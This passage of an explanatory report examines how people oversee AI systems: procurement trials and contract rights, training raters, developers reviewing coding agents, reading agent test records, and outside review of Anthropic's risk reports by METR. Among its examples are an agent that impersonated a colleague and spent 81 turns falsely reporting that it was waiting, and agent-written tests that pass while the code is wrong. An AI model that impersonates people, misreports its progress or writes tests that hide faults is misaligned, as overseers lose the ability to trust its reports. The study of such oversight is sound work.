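| Trial of the investigators | City analysts | False accusations stay above the limit the city set beforehand |
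| Contract | Purchasing officer, lawyers | The vendor refuses logs, hidden tests, control of the threshold or a right to suspend |
| Acceptance | Someone who did not choose the product, then the official who signs | A serious objection remains unanswered |

After acceptance, the city should run the 1,000 trial households through every new version before it goes live. This takes little work because the findings for those households are already known, though the cases will gradually become outdated. Investigators could also examine 200 randomly chosen households each quarter without seeing their scores. About eight of those would involve fraud, too few to show whether the score still catches 60% of fraud cases. But about 192 would be innocent, and the score should flag about 15 of them. If it flagged 30, the city would have good reason to suspend it.

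### Paperwork or leverage

The best evidence that such rules can become paperwork is how agencies have classified their own systems. The agency that wants to use a tool largely decides how closely anyone must examine it. FedScoop reports that in the most recent federal inventories of AI use, agencies often concluded that a tool was not high-impact if it did not directly make the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that such a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still escape the safeguards. OPM, by contrast, complained that overcautious agencies were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

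An agency can also complete its documents without measuring whether oversight works. It could publish its inventory, file an impact assessment and train its staff, and still not know how many of the system's errors those staff catch. Publication at least lets outsiders challenge a doubtful exemption or waiver.

Those who see purchasing as the main point of leverage can cite vendors' strong opposition to GSA's clause. More than 75 comments arrived over the summer of 2026. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government contracts, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The opposition alone proves little, since companies may resist a rule because it is costly as well as because it is effective. But the government obtained the right to run hidden tests and suspend a model by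 making it a condition of sale, and few overseers in the earlier cases had that right.

A government can also use that leverage for purposes other than catching errors. An executive order from July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most references to these principles from its final clause, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that people could interpret that phrase in very different ways. Anex-Ries thinks the final wording leaves less room for political pressure on vendors than earlier drafts did, though some remains. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance to support the administration's "truth-seeking" and "ideological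 neutrality" directives. An official who dislikes a model's answers can use a right to suspend it as easily as one who has found a fault. This is a reason to publish the grounds for suspension and the test results.

An agency keeps some leverage after it signs a contract. OMB's purchasing rules apply again when the contract is renewed, and GSA's contracting officers may add the new clause to existing contracts. The agency also controls its own reviewers' workload, training and authority, whatever the vendor agreed to. But once staff have started using the system, the agency cannot easily get a fair comparison with how they performed before they had it. The city in the example could make that comparison only because it tested its investigators before they came to rely on the score.

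## Human review inside companies that build AI

A government that buys an AI model can test only what the developer sells. By then, people at the company have checked the model at several stages. Some rate its answers during training, and others review the code that AI agents write, read the records of test runs or decide whether to release the model. Outsiders rarely see how well these checks work. In 2026 Anthropic gave unusual access to METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

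### Rating answers for training

Language models learn partly from people's choices. In a common method, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to give scores that predict such choices. If two answers have scores a and b, the usual formula for the probability that a rater picks the first is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If raters prefer one of two answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.4 higher. Random errors shrink this gap but don't reverse it, so a company can tolerate a fair number of careless ratings. Mistakes that raters share do more damage, because if 60% of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher score. Training then makes the language model more likely to give confident wrong answers, even to requests that no rater saw. An AI assistant may not help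 raters much, since the people who had one in Shi and colleagues' study corrected fewer of a model's mistakes.

Someone also has to oversee the rating work. Anthropic uses automatic filters to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A technology blogger points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. A contractor who judges one answer at a time is unlikely to notice that a filter is off. Staff could have found the gap by regularly using the contractors' system to send a request that the filters should block.

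### Who reads the code that AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). The company disclosed the figure in a report in which it warned that models might one day build their own successors with little human input (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*). WinBuzzer argues that the main risk has moved from writing software to reviewing it.

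The 80% figure does not show how carefully anyone read the code. Anthropic also uses Claude as a reviewer, and has reported that this automated reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. Those bugs had got past the company's checks at the time, so catching a third of them would be an improvement. That fraction does not account for false alarms, however, and if there were too many, checking them would take up the time that automated review was supposed to save.

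Human review could easily become the bottleneck. Suppose a team produces ten code changes a day and spends half an hour reviewing each one, or five hours in total. If agents quadruple the output, review will take 20 hours a day unless people read faster or skip parts. Other work can also limit output. If coding takes half the time a change requires, and nobody can speed up the other half, even instant coding only doubles the output. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to non-coding work, though some colleagues there disagree with Kwa's model.

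No AI lab has published figures that show whether human review is what limits its progress. The limit may instead be the computing power available for experiments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks at the company. The best evidence about review comes from developers' descriptions of their own work.

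### How experienced developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each. All the developers used coding agents at work at least once a week, and 12 used them daily. The researchers found four forms of oversight.

Some developers set limits before handing over a task. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file that explained the codebase to it. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control either way, including one whose agent came from another team, which had probably also chosen the model.

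Developers also planned the work with the agent. They agreed on a design, sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves, and divided the job into parts small enough to test separately. One had learned from experience that an agent left alone would make an important technical decision, lose track of it hours later, and make a different one elsewhere in the project. Developers found it difficult to know how much to spell out, because an agent may not account for requirements, such as security, that an experienced programmer takes for granted.

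The developers rarely watched the agent live. Most never read its reasoning as it worked, and they noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Two said that correcting an agent partway through was inefficient or unreliable, and one of them usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers didn't watch live because they gave their agents small, quick tasks.

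Most of the oversight the developers described happened afterwards, and how thorough it was depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

Developers found an agent's code harder to review than their own. One participant compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. Another, who only wanted to change a font size, spent quite a while working out how the code was organised. Corrections added to the work because an agent that fixes one fault may alter other parts of the program, so the developer has to read everything again.

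Many therefore relied on tests, short programs that run the code and check the result, and took the code to be correct if the tests passed. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code at all if the tests fully captured what the designer wanted. That is hard to achieve, especially when the agent also writes the tests. For example, a company might ask an agent to delete accounts that have been inactive for a year. If the agent takes "inactive" to mean that the customer has bought nothing, it might write tests that create accounts without purchases and check that the program deletes them. Those tests would all pass, but the program would delete the accounts of customers who log in every day without buying anything.

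Developers also took shortcuts by assuming that the agent had followed the agreed plan or by skimming its summary of the changes. They trusted the agent more when they knew less about the work. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt reassured when their answers agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes.

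Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to more material than anyone can read, but their interviews can't show how many bugs get through as a result. The sample was also narrow. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk, and most of the 17 had generous budgets for using agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and concerned small tasks, so developers may behave differently with agents that work for hours. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in which a human reviewer stopped a harmful code change.

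### Reading the records of test runs

Developers also test a model by giving it long tasks and recording every message, action and result. These records can reveal faults that don't show in the final answer. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the record contained evidence that the agent was wrong before the run failed. In 88% of the runs with such evidence, or about 60, no agent acted on it.

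In one record, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner over chat where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A person could see this by reading the record, but the outcome alone would show only that the agent hadn't found the code.

People can also misread a record. In 45% of one set of failures, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled those runs mostly blamed a different agent. Wang and colleagues found the shutdowns with a simple text search, so this finding doesn't depend on interpretation. Separate copies of Claude did the rest of the reading, one for each run. The researchers left out seven records of more than 200,000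 characters because they thought neither a person nor a model could read them in one pass.

These were public research systems, but AI companies face the same problem with far more text. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or models. People would then examine what the software selects, as they do when coding agents' commands are approved automatically. Inspecting a model's internals can add evidence that the written record lacks, but someone still has to decide whether the findings should delay a release.

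### Who signs a risk report

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. The company already issued a system card, which describes tests and safeguards, with each new model. A risk report appears every three to six months and covers all models in public use, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It is supposed to explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining danger.

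Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out who takes part:

| Who | What they do | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Internal experts | Assess the risks and draft the report | They advise |
| Other employees | Give feedback; at least 200 receive the full final version | They can object or report a breach of the policy |
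| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the report | They decide on development and release |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive the report and the decision | They must approve only in one special case |
| Outside reviewer | Publishes a commentary | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors. The trust and the board learn of the decision after the two executives have made it, unless the company's argument for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

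Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the models have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. These protections are sensible, but whether the strictest form of review applies depends largely on the company's own judgment about the threshold.

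One way to cross the threshold is for the rate of AI progress to double, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement, so doubling the rate means making that much progress in one year. Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, even if it has not observed one.

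### What the August report left out

In an outside review of the February report, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and crude to support much of a conclusion. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests.

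The second report, a 186-page document published on 14 August, described an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. Its best tests no longer helped much because the models were already scoring at the top of the scale, so the rating depended more on the estimate of how much AI was speeding up research.

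The public version gave the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

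The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it would have fit a speed-up of 1.2 equally well. Readers needed to know how close the figure was to two, because a doubling counts as dramatic acceleration under the policy. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The understatement therefore did not hide a high risk of catastrophe, but it left the public with a poor idea of how soon stronger safeguards might become necessary.

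### What the outside reviewer saw

METR's access to Anthropic varied a great deal during the autumn. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model, along with information from the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal report alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more:

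| Review | What METR could use | What Anthropic could change |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and its own tests | It could review and edit the text |
| Misalignment section of the August report (October) | The internal report | It could redact or veto the review, and did neither |
| Acceleration of research (November) | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

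For the November assessment, METR saw training measurements, how much computing power each area used, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. It also learned when each model became available to most employees, which outsiders can't tell from launch dates. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Anthropic paid no fee but let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

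Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence that readers can check comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

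In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their own work about 12-fold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why this need not contradict METR's estimate. Research takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

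METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess, so readers can't check it. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that the details were commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, and both favor redaction, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular redaction protected the public or the business. METR could at least say where redactions affected its conclusions.

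The review also came late, on 5 November, when METR published it 113 days after the date the August report applied to. If progress was twice as fast as before, the models had improved in that time by as much as they once did in seven and a half months. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its policy requires a full outside review of the next risk report on models past the threshold if the public version is heavily redacted.

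### Auditors under the White House accord

So far, each company has largely decided for itself what outsiders may examine. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027 for internal controls, which are a company's own checks, such as a rule that a second person must approve any change to the code that trains a model.

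The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. If the standards only require somebody to review every code change, a company could comply with reviewers who skim the summary and trust the tests. Complying without careful review would be harder if the company had to plant faults and report how many its reviewers catch.

The auditors will also need to see material that a company doesn't publish. METR, for example, read the private version of Anthropic's August report.
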